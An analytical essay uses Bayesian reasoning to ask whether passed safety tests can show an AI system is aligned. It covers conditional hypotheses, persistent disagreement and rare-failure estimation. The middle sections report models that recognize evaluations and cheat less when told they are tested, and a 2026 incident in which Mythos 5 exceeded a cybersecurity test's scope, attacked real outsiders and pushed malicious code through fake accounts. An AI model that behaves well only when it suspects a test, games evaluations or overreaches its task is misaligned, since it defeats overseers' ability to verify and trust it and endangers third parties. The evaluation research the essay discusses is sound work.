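How much Ben should update on a search that finds nothing depends on where he thinks a conditional system would misbehave. Suppose the testers try a new batch of inputs, and Ann and Ben agree that a conditional system would have an even chance of misbehaving on at least one of them. If nothing goes wrong, the likelihood ratio of sound to conditional is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and Ben's odds for "sound" rise from 1:9 to 2:9. The odds change because the two hypotheses now make different predictions. If ten such batches turned up nothing, each with an even chance of exposing a conditional system that had passed the earlier ones, the odds would rise by a factor of 1,024. Ben's probability for "sound" would reach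 0.99, and Ann's would be higher.

Ben may not accept that every batch reaches half of what remains. He might assign 40 percent of his probability for the conditional hypothesis to systems that misbehave only when real money is at stake and nobody is checking. No batch that testers are willing to try would reach those systems. However many batches find no misbehavior, his odds of sound against conditional can't rise above 1 to 3.6, a probability of 0.22. If Ann makes the same allowance, her limit is 0.96. Testing would rule out some conditional systems without bringing the two of them much closer. Ann and Ben would have to rely on their priors to judge how many conditional systems the testers can't reach.

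### Is the conditional hypothesis contrived?

The hypothesis that a system behaves well only on the inputs people test can seem like something Ben made up to protect his position. If so, he should give it a low probability, which would end the dispute. Suppose Ben keeps his probability of 0.50 for "faulty" but divides the rest in the same ratio as Ann, giving 0.45 to "sound" and 0.05 to "conditional". His probability for "sound" then starts 0.27 below Ann's, but after 100 passed tests his is 0.895 and hers is 0.899. All of their lasting disagreement comes from the odds of "sound" against "conditional", so if an argument settled those odds, testing would resolve the rest.

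Santos-Grueiro considers the objection that training favors simple solutions, and so would tend not to produce the extra machinery that conditional behavior needs. He answers that training does not reliably exclude such behavior, because his small model acquired it through ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples. But those examples deliberately taught the model the two rules. His result shows that a model can easily learn to behave conditionally when its training rewards it for doing so. To justify his 0.45, Ben needs the stronger claim that ordinary training is likely to produce such behavior when nobody asks for it.

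Ben's better defense is that many conditional systems are mundane. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes strategic dependence on the setting, where a system behaves differently in order to pursue different objectives, from plain fragility, where it relies on regularities in the tests and goes wrong without them. The two look the same within the tests, and the conditional hypothesis covers both. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. It isn't contrived to suspect that such a car might drive badly in winter.

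Developers look for failures in order to fix them. If they keep adjusting a system until it passes the test suite, any remaining faults will be outside the suite, which explains why the system would go wrong only on untested inputs. The objection that a hypothesis is contrived therefore has more force against the claim that a system is waiting to misbehave than against the claim that it has ordinary blind spots. This still leaves open how common serious blind spots are in systems that have passed extensive tests. Ann and Ben would have to judge that from what they know about how developers build such systems, because the record of passes is consistent with serious blind spots being either common or rare.

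### Green emeralds

Rivals like Ben's exist in every science. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example in 1955, and *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) reviews it. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. Calling "green" the simpler word does not help much. Goodman pointed out that people who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

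Ann can fairly object that the mere existence of a rival hypothesis is no reason to take it seriously, since nobody doubts the color of emeralds on these grounds. Ben cannot justify his 0.45 by pointing out that the conditional hypothesis fits the record, or by citing Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because the hypothesis would still fit and the theorem would still hold if the hypothesis deserved a probability of one in a billion.

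The odds between "green" and "grue" are frozen too, but this does no harm, because everyone's odds overwhelmingly favor "green". Scorzato connects the generalizations people are willing to project into the future with the models scientists regard as the state of the art. Chemists have such a model for emeralds, and it gives no role to the date on which someone first sees one. Researchers have no comparably settled account of when a trained AI system will behave in new circumstances as it did in tests. An emerald also cannot respond to being examined. Comparing AI with the rest of science therefore shows that Ann's position is normal, but not that Ben's odds are wrong.

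In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a far more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of example. He compares a system that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity, at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Both fit all the data from before that date. Arvan argues that there are infinitely many misaligned rules of this kind for every aligned one, so safety testing can at best give an illusion that the problem is solved, and alignment research is "a fool's errand".

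Even infinitely many rival hypotheses can have a small total probability. Suppose an observer gives probability 0.5 to a system that is always truthful and divides the other 0.5 among systems that start lying in a particular year, with 0.25 for the first year, 0.125 for the second, and so on, halving each time. After five years without a lie, the remaining rivals account for only 0.016 of the original probability, and the observer's probability for the truthful system is 0.97. For any observer who accepts countable additivity, the total probability of later dates must approach zero, though observers may disagree about how long that takes. The date in Arvan's example has since passed without any AI system gaining power over humanity.

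His argument is stronger when the switch depends on circumstances instead of the date. Arvan notes that no safety test has examined how a language model behaves when it has real power over humanity, such as control of critical infrastructure, because no model has ever had it. Testers can simulate such control, but they must assume that the system would treat the real thing the same way. A system that would behave well until it had that power and then misuse it would pass every test that didn't give it that power, and years of good behavior without it would not be evidence against this possibility.

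## Disagreement about what a passed test shows

Ann and Ben have so far agreed about what each hypothesis predicts. Savage's convergence result and the standard models of learning in economics assume this kind of agreement. Real testers know less about what each hypothesis predicts, because the grading program may accept bad answers, the questions may be too easy, and nobody knows how often misaligned systems pass a given test.

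### Learning from tests of unknown quality

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) modeled observers in this position in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. The world is in state A or state B, and two observers see the same endless series of signals, each either a or b. Given the state, the signals are independent and a has a fixed chance of appearing, but the observers are unsure what that chance is. For an AI system, A can mean that it is aligned and B that it is not, and each signal can be an automated grader's verdict, "clean" (a) or "flagged" (b). An observer might expect an aligned system to get clean verdicts 75 percent of the time and a misaligned one 25 percent, while allowing that both figures could be wrong.

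Let ρ be the share of clean verdicts in the long run. Before the tests, the observer has a probability density for ρ in each state, f_A(ρ) if the system is aligned and f_B(ρ) if it is not. Both densities are above zero everywhere, so the observer rules out no value of ρ. With prior probabilities π_A and π_B, the observer's probability that the system is aligned tends to

1 / (1 + (π_B / π_A) × f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ))

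In odds form, the limiting odds are the prior odds times f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ).

If the observer knew that the chances were 75 and 25 percent, each clean verdict would triple the odds of alignment and each flag would divide them by three, so the odds would grow or shrink without limit. In the formula, however, an infinite record contributes only one likelihood ratio. The observer learns ρ more and more exactly from the verdicts, and once ρ is known, further verdicts add nothing. The observer still cannot tell whether ρ is the rate of an aligned system or of a misaligned one that the grader treats leniently, because both would produce the same record. The observers do come to agree about future verdicts, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies.

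Acemoglu and colleagues think that observers who are certain of the chances of each test result behave strangely. Suppose 600 of 1,000 verdicts are clean. That rate fits neither alignment nor misalignment, but the likelihood ratio favors alignment by about 10⁹⁵ to 1, and the observer goes on forecasting 75 percent clean verdicts forever. A sensible person would begin to doubt the assumed chances. In one of the paper's examples, inspectors search for a covert nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like strong evidence of a program, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a problem with the measurements. In the same way, if a system passes every test anyone devises, an observer may eventually trust the tests less.

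### Tiny doubts and lasting disagreement

The paper's main example needs only a little doubt about the grader. In a version with invented figures, Eva thinks it two-thirds likely that the system is aligned, and Finn one-third. Each is 99 percent confident that the grader works. If it does, Eva expects it to clear an aligned system 75 percent of the time and a misaligned one 25 percent, while Finn expects 77 and 23 percent, all within half a percentage point. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the grader is worthless, in which case ρ could take any value whether or not the system is aligned.

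Suppose the true share is 75 percent, and that the record matches it exactly at every stage.

| Verdicts | Eva: aligned | Finn: aligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 20,000 | 0.9999 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For the first thousand verdicts, Finn can attribute the difference between 75 and 77 percent to chance, and he becomes nearly certain that the system is aligned. Later he can't, so he concludes that the grader is worthless and returns to his prior. If ρ were 77 percent, Finn would learn the truth and Eva would return to her prior. If it were 60 percent, both would return to their priors. Whatever ρ is, their probabilities that the system is aligned end up about a third apart or more. Both expect this, since each is 99 percent sure of learning the truth and nearly as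 sure that the other will not.

The general theorem covers every version of the model in which the observers know the chances, including those in which they expect exactly the same ones. In each case, one can add doubts that shrink toward zero and still leave both observers almost certain of a substantial permanent disagreement. Eva's and Finn's 1 percent could be one in a million if their bands were narrow enough not to overlap. Each observer does become more confident of learning the truth as the doubts shrink, but agreement also requires each to expect the *other* to learn it.

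Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that the temporary near-agreement in the table occurs more generally. If the observers would agree without the doubts, and the doubts are small enough, their opinions can come as close as one likes and stay that close for as long as one likes before diverging. A test program of realistic size might end before the divergence appears.

### When agreement survives

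Finn's reaction is implausible, since nobody who expected 77 percent would discard the grader on seeing 75. He does so because his density drops sharply at the edge of his band. The paper's results for smoother densities give a better idea of when to worry.

Suppose one observer expects 80 percent clean verdicts from an aligned system and 20 percent from a misaligned one, while another expects 60 percent and 40 percent. Both start at even odds, and ρ turns out to be 80 percent. The first observer becomes nearly certain that the system is aligned. For the second, 80 percent matches neither expectation, but it is 20 points from the figure for an aligned system and 40 points from the figure for a misaligned one.

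If the second observer's uncertainty follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the likelihood ratio is about 400 to 1 in favor of alignment. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it is about 26 billion to 1, so the two observers agree more closely when the second is less uncertain. If the density instead falls with the square of the distance, the ratio is (40 / 20)² = 4, however narrow the curve. The second observer's probability of alignment then stops at 0.8, leaving a permanent gap of 0.2 between the two observers.

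More generally, suppose the observed share is the one that one observer expects in a given state. Agreement survives if, at that share, the other observer's likelihood ratio of any other state to that state goes to zero as the doubts shrink. The theorem assumes that these ratios converge uniformly near that share. Normal and exponential densities satisfy the condition, but densities with fatter tails, such as the Pareto and Student's t, do not.

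Ordinary uncertainty can produce fat tails. An observer who assumes a normal distribution but is unsure of its variance ends up with a t-distribution, which has fat tails, and people who are unsure how far to trust their own estimate of a test's accuracy are in much the same position. But the size of the lasting gap depends on how far apart the observers' expectations are. With the inverse-square density and Eva's and Finn's expectations of 75 and 77 percent, two observers who started at even odds would end up only about 0.0015 apart. Under smooth opinions, a large permanent disagreement requires people who expect quite different results from the tests, as Ann and Ben seem to.

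### A remark that divides Ann and Ben

Opinions can also move apart after a short record. Nielsen and Stewart's condition for polarization with respect to an event is that the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the more doubtful observer and above 1 for the other. This condition applies to any finite record, because the whole record counts as one piece of evidence.

One of their examples shows how suddenly shared evidence can split two people's opinions. Two people disagree about whether it rained in Lisbon last Tuesday. One gives rain a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. Somebody then tosses a fair coin. Before seeing the result, both give probability ½ to the claim that the coin and the weather match, meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain. If they see heads, the claim is true exactly if it rained, so their probabilities for it become 0.1 and 0.9. If they see tails, their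 probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1.

Psychologists had taken such behavior as a sign of bias. In a 1979 study, people with opposite views on the death penalty read the same conflicting research, and each side grew more confident in its own view. Two psychologists commented that no normative strategy could account for this, but Nielsen and Stewart reply that ordinary Bayesian updating can.

Suppose that Ann and Ben have dismissed the "faulty" hypothesis, so that Ann gives 0.9 to "sound" and 0.1 to "conditional", and Ben the reverse. In the next test the system does everything right, but it also writes that the scenario looks artificial and that someone may be testing it.

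Ann reads this as candor. She thinks a sound system would voice such a suspicion in 30 percent of tests, and a system with something to hide in only 10 percent. Ben thinks a system whose good behavior depends on spotting tests must be looking for them, so he expects the remark in 30 percent of tests from a conditional system and in 10 percent from a sound one. The likelihood ratio of sound to conditional is 3 for Ann and ⅓ for Ben, so her probability for "sound" rises to 0.96 and his falls to 0.04. A pass without the remark moves their probabilities closer together, to 0.875 and 0.125.

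If the system makes the remark in 30 of 100 tests, Ann becomes almost certain that it is sound and Ben that it is conditional, each to within one in ten million. Yet their forecasts of test results are identical throughout, so the total variation distance between those forecasts is always zero. Both start by giving probability 0.9 to a remark rate of 30 percent and 0.1 to a rate of 10 percent, Ann because she thinks the system is sound and Ben because he thinks it is conditional.

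Suppose Ann and Ben are less certain what the remark means, and each gives probability 0.8 to their own reading and 0.2 to the other's. A long-run rate of 30 percent then leaves two possibilities, that the system is sound and Ann's reading is right, or that it is conditional and Ben's is. Ann's prior probabilities for these were 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so her odds settle at 36 to 1, a probability of 0.97 for "sound". Ben's probability settles at 0.03. More tests would not move either of them. Each has also become more confident of their own reading, from 0.8 to 0.97, although no result bore on that question separately.

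### Which public signals can polarize

In this version, Ann and Ben agree on how often the system would make the remark in each of the four combinations of system and reading. Their disagreement about what a result shows is now a disagreement about a second unknown fact. In *Bayesian Polarization* (2026), the economist Tuval Danenberg proves that the beliefs of such observers can move further apart on every question at once.

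The central example has two issues, economic policy and immigration. One person gives probability 5/8 to the liberal policy being best on each issue, and the other gives it 3/8. They learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. On each issue, the first person's probability for the liberal policy rises to 3/4 and the second's falls to 1/4. An earlier theorem by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff rules out such opposite movements when there is only one question, with a finite, ordered set of answers, and the observers agree how probable the signal is under each answer. Ann and Ben can polarize because they are uncertain about what the remark means as well as about the system.

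Danenberg also works out which signals can keep two observers polarized on two questions, however often they see such signals. The signals must leave several possibilities that no further signal can tell apart. Under a mild technical assumption, there are three conditions on those possibilities:

- *Spanning*: both the surviving possibilities and the eliminated ones include the highest and the lowest answer to each question.
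- *Balance*: the signals do not point clearly toward high answers on both questions, or toward low answers on both.
- *Non-compensation*: the signals do not systematically pair a high answer on one question with a low answer on the other.

With two yes-or-no questions, the only set of survivors that satisfies all three is "yes to both" and "no to both". If "yes" means that the system is sound and that the remark is candor, a remark rate of 30 percent leaves exactly this set in Ann and Ben's case. A rate of 10 percent would leave the mixed possibilities, and Ann and Ben's probabilities for "sound" would settle at 0.69 and 0.31, much closer than before. But both think it 74 percent likely that the rate is 30 percent, so both expect the tests to widen their disagreement.

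Bayesian updating does rule out stronger kinds of polarization. Ann and Ben move apart on each question, but not on every combination of the two. Ann's probability that the system is sound *and* the remark is candor rises from 0.72 to 0.97, and Ben's also rises, from 0.02 to 0.03. Danenberg proves that observers can diverge on all claims of this form, which say that every answer is at least some given level, after a single signal but not in the limit of infinitely many. No single signal can make them diverge on all claims that raising an answer can never make false, a larger class that includes claims such as "at least one answer is high". Polarization on such combinations would therefore be harder to defend as rational than polarization on each issue separately.

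### How often models suspect a test

Remarks like the one in the example are now common. Researchers look for them in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, and they also question models directly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured both after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, acted against real people uninvolved in the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

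In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether the models attacked outsiders. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its chain of thought in 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards, in an open-ended question, what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Anthropic's newer models scored far higher on both measures.

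So a model can often recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports an even wider gap for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In AISI's tests, that model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time and disclosed this in 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72 and 11 percent. If Ann and Ben counted only the times the system said it was being tested, they would miss most of its ability to recognize tests.

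By December 2026 the unprompted figure had risen steeply. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had also risen, from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

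Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools, which give some access to a model's internal states, reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treats the situation as a test and that this shapes a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, takes these figures from Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. The 43 percent is compatible with the 96 percent because a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought.

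Models also mistake real use for testing. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model stated it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal, real-world use. In the July incident, Mythos 5 insisted, for reasons the researchers judged invalid, that a real software maintainer was simulated.

### Whether the suspicion changes behavior

In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic may have trained better models, or the newer models may have recognized an alignment test and behaved accordingly. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment. Like Ann and Ben, Anthropic and AISI have the same results, but they disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's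 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Ben's side can cite experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested and measure how its behavior changes. In a talk, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described some in which removing this awareness made covert harmful behavior more common and adding it made such behavior rarer. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, calls the direction of the effect counterintuitive, though it is what Ben would predict. The researcher who posts as peralice (2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that points the same way in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. It used a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheats. Adding a sentence at the start that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior lowered the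 cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher tested only the one sentence that seemed most likely to matter and calls the work very tentative.

Ann can answer that a model may notice a test without behaving differently in it, just as a person who spots a hidden camera may go on exactly as before. Anthropic in effect asks this of Claude in its written principles, which allow it to flag a suspected test but tell it to behave as if the consequences could be real. Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to the added sentence.

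The best evidence for her is an OpenAI paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen 2026), which compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar decisions during real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose moved the rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved it substantially in the other. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, so in these cases the tests made the models look less safe than they were.

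The experiments may agree better than they first appear to. The sentence added for Fable 5.2 announced a test and also revealed what the test measured, and that kind of information mattered in OpenAI's study. The effect may also depend on what the model suspects. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would if it thought they were real, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, while one that suspects a test of its alignment may misbehave less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of their runs, so its 32 percent rate of attempted attacks is hard to interpret.

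The size of the effect determines how strongly a pass supports the claim that a system is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that a conditional system misbehaves in half of the tests in which it suspects nothing and in none of the others. If it suspects a test 2 percent of the time, it passes with probability 0.51, and ten passes raise Ben's probability for "sound" from 0.10 to 0.99. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, it passes with probability 0.98, and ten passes raise his probability only to 0.12. Someone who thinks that suspicion leaves behavior unchanged would not discount passes in this way. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 acts on its awareness but gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changes what the model does.

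## How many tests agreement would take

Tests that can tell two hypotheses apart may still take a long time to do so. Suppose Ann and Ben leave out the conditional hypothesis and ask only whether the system is sound or faulty. Ben starts with odds of 10 to 1 for "faulty" over "sound" and will be satisfied only when they fall to 1 to 100, so they must shrink by a factor of 1,000.

If a faulty system fails each test with probability f, every pass multiplies Ben's odds by 1 − f. In logarithms, every pass moves them by the same amount, so that

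passes needed ≈ change wanted in log-odds / information per test

The change Ben wants is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The information per test is −ln(1 − f), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses if the system is sound. For small f, it is almost exactly f.

| Failure rate of a faulty system | Information per test | Passes Ben needs | Average wait for a faulty system's first failure |
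|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.051 | 135 | 20 tests |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 69,000 | 10,000 tests |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000001 | 6.9 million | 1 million tests |

The last column is shorter because a single failure settles the question, while passes only add up.

Ben's starting point matters much less than the failure rate. If he had begun at 1,000 to 1, a hundred times more doubtful, he would need only two-thirds more passes, whereas if the failure rate were a hundred times lower, he would need a hundred times as many.

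Ann and Ben may also mean different things by "faulty". If Ann means a system that fails 1 test in 20, then 65 passes lower her odds to 1 to 100. If Ben means one that fails 1 in 10,000, the same 65 passes leave his odds at about 9.9 to 1, down from 10 to 1. The value of f is the kind of further assumption that Gaifman and Snir said any estimate of the long run needs.

### Hypotheses that differ only slightly

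Ben needs relatively few passes in these examples because a sound system never fails. Suppose that a faulty system fails 1 test in 1,000, so that Ben needs about 6,900 passes. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1 percent of good runs, it flags a sound system in 1 percent of tests and a faulty one in 1.1 percent. A flag no longer proves that the system is faulty, and the average information per test drops from 0.001 to about 0.00005. Ben now needs about 146,000 tests, 21 times as many.

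When two hypotheses give nearly equal flag rates, the information per test is roughly the square of the difference between the rates, divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the flag rate. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tests, to about 565,000. These figures are averages. Over 146,000 tests, chance typically shifts the log-odds by about 3.7 in either direction, more than half of the 6.9 that Ben wants.

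As long as the difference stays the same, the information grows in proportion to the number of tests, so the difference can delay agreement but not prevent it, however small it is. A difference that shrinks as testing continues can prevent agreement, and differences may well shrink if each new test resembles the earlier ones more closely.

Ben gives the conditional hypothesis odds of 9 to 1 over "sound". Suppose that some tests can now expose a conditional system, and that its chance of failing is 1/2 on the first test, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. Then n passes favor "sound" by a likelihood ratio of n + 1, and Ben's odds reach 1 to 100 after 899 passes. If the chances of failing are instead the squares of these (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), the ratio never exceeds 2, and Ben's odds never fall below 4.5 to 1.

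QuantEcon states the general rule, which Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948. It applies when results are independent and neither hypothesis rules out a result that the other allows. If the differences between the hypotheses' predictions, suitably measured, add up to infinity, an infinite sequence of results almost surely identifies the true hypothesis. If the total is finite, even an infinite sequence is inconclusive.

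### Agreeing about the whole future

Agreement about the whole future takes even longer. In QuantEcon's simulations of the skeptic and the optimist, the average distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.30 between 500 and 2,000 tosses. After 2,000 tosses, the distance was below 0.30 in 68 percent of the runs.

For a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time, the distance after n tosses is about 5.85/√n. It falls to 0.01 after about 340,000 tosses, but the two observers' forecasts of the next toss come within 0.01 of each other after about 700.

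### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem before modern AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

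In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm such a rate by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, a single copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

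Littlewood and Strigini modeled an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, using a particular prior to represent that ignorance. They found that after any failure-free period, this observer should put the chance of lasting as long again at one half. (Cara's even spread over pass rates gives almost the same answer.) The observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to a billion more. Anyone who reaches that confidence sooner must get most of it from their prior.

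Fixing failures as they appear gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

AI systems are easier to test in one respect, because developers can run many copies faster than people would use them. If each test takes a minute, 10,000 copies can complete Ben's 6.9 million tests in about half a day. If each test is a programming task that takes a day, the copies need almost two years.

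Reliability engineers also have a method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, that makes the answer depend less on one person's prior. An assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic conclusion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews and extends the method.

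For example, suppose a group of observers agree only that the failure rate has at least an even chance of being 1 in 100,000 or lower. They want to be 99 percent sure that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts half its weight at 1 in 100,000 and half just above 1 in 10,000, because that is the unacceptable rate that takes the most passes to rule out. An observer with that prior becomes 99 percent sure after about 51,000 passes. By then everyone in the group is at least as confident, however much their priors differ otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive similar worst-case figures for the probability that software will keep running without failure.

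This gives the number of tests needed for agreement, but only for people who share the starting assumption. Ben might not give even odds to such a low failure rate.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

A failure that happens once in a million requests will happen about once a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that events almost impossible to observe in testing will become noticeable at the current scale of use. Since 2025 researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare failures without running millions of tests.

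Counting passes and failures discards information. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a pass is recorded the same way whether the chance of failure was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, instead uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the prompt produces an unwanted behavior. It forecasts how high the largest elicitation probability would be in a much bigger set of prompts.

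The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt in a set, then −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the set grows tenfold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 prompt in 10 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and 1 in 100 has one of at least one in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, p is about 0.002 for the riskiest prompt in 1,000 and 0.065 for the riskiest in 100,000. Testers who had tried 100 prompts once each would probably have seen no bad answers, but they could predict that a set of 100,000 would contain a prompt that produces one about 1 time in 15.

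Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and extrapolated to sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts tried to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. In extrapolations from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A cruder method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, forecast too low a value 72 percent of the time.

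The longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. The researchers used only sets they could measure directly, because they needed true values for comparison. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the results do not show how well the method works when users start asking different things.

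In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of any harmful answer. The researchers altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples.

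They also showed that checking only one answer per request can greatly understate how many requests a model will answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied models that developers had trained further to make some failure rarer. In one example, a model learned to compare secret tokens without leaking information. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures before or after this training. A system that fails in 3 of every 2,000 runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of having none, so these results suggest only that the failure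 rate is below about that level, and cannot show whether the training helped.

The method undoes the change from training, then keeps pushing the model the same way until failures become common. It measures the failure rate there and how fast that rate is changing, then extrapolates back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labeled runs and some unlabeled ones, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Ruling out a rate that high by direct testing would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

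Other methods aim to estimate rarer events or to need less preparation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and concentrates its sampling on partial answers that seem to be heading toward the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, though only in very small models. Some methods searched for inputs that would trigger the event, found none, and estimated its probability as zero. Others tended to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best choice depends on how harmful an underestimate would be, so Ben might reasonably prefer a method that Ann thinks raises too many false alarms.

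With these methods, settling a dispute about a known kind of failure might take thousands of runs instead of millions. But testers must specify the failure in advance and have a reliable way to recognize it, and the prompts must resemble those in real use. A system that misbehaves only in response to a trigger could still get a reassuring estimate if the tested prompts never include that trigger.

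### Test results that come in clusters

The counts for Ann and Ben assume that test results are independent given each hypothesis, but real test suites often contain many variations on a few situations. Suppose that 1,000 tests come from 50 scenarios with 20 versions each, and that a faulty system has a 5 percent chance of mishandling a scenario, in which case it fails all 20 versions. If the system passes all 1,000 tests, the results count as only 50 independent passes. The likelihood ratio in favor of "sound" is then about 13, but Ben would calculate about 2 × 10²² if he treated the tests as independent. To reach odds of 1 to 100, he needs passes on 135 different scenarios.

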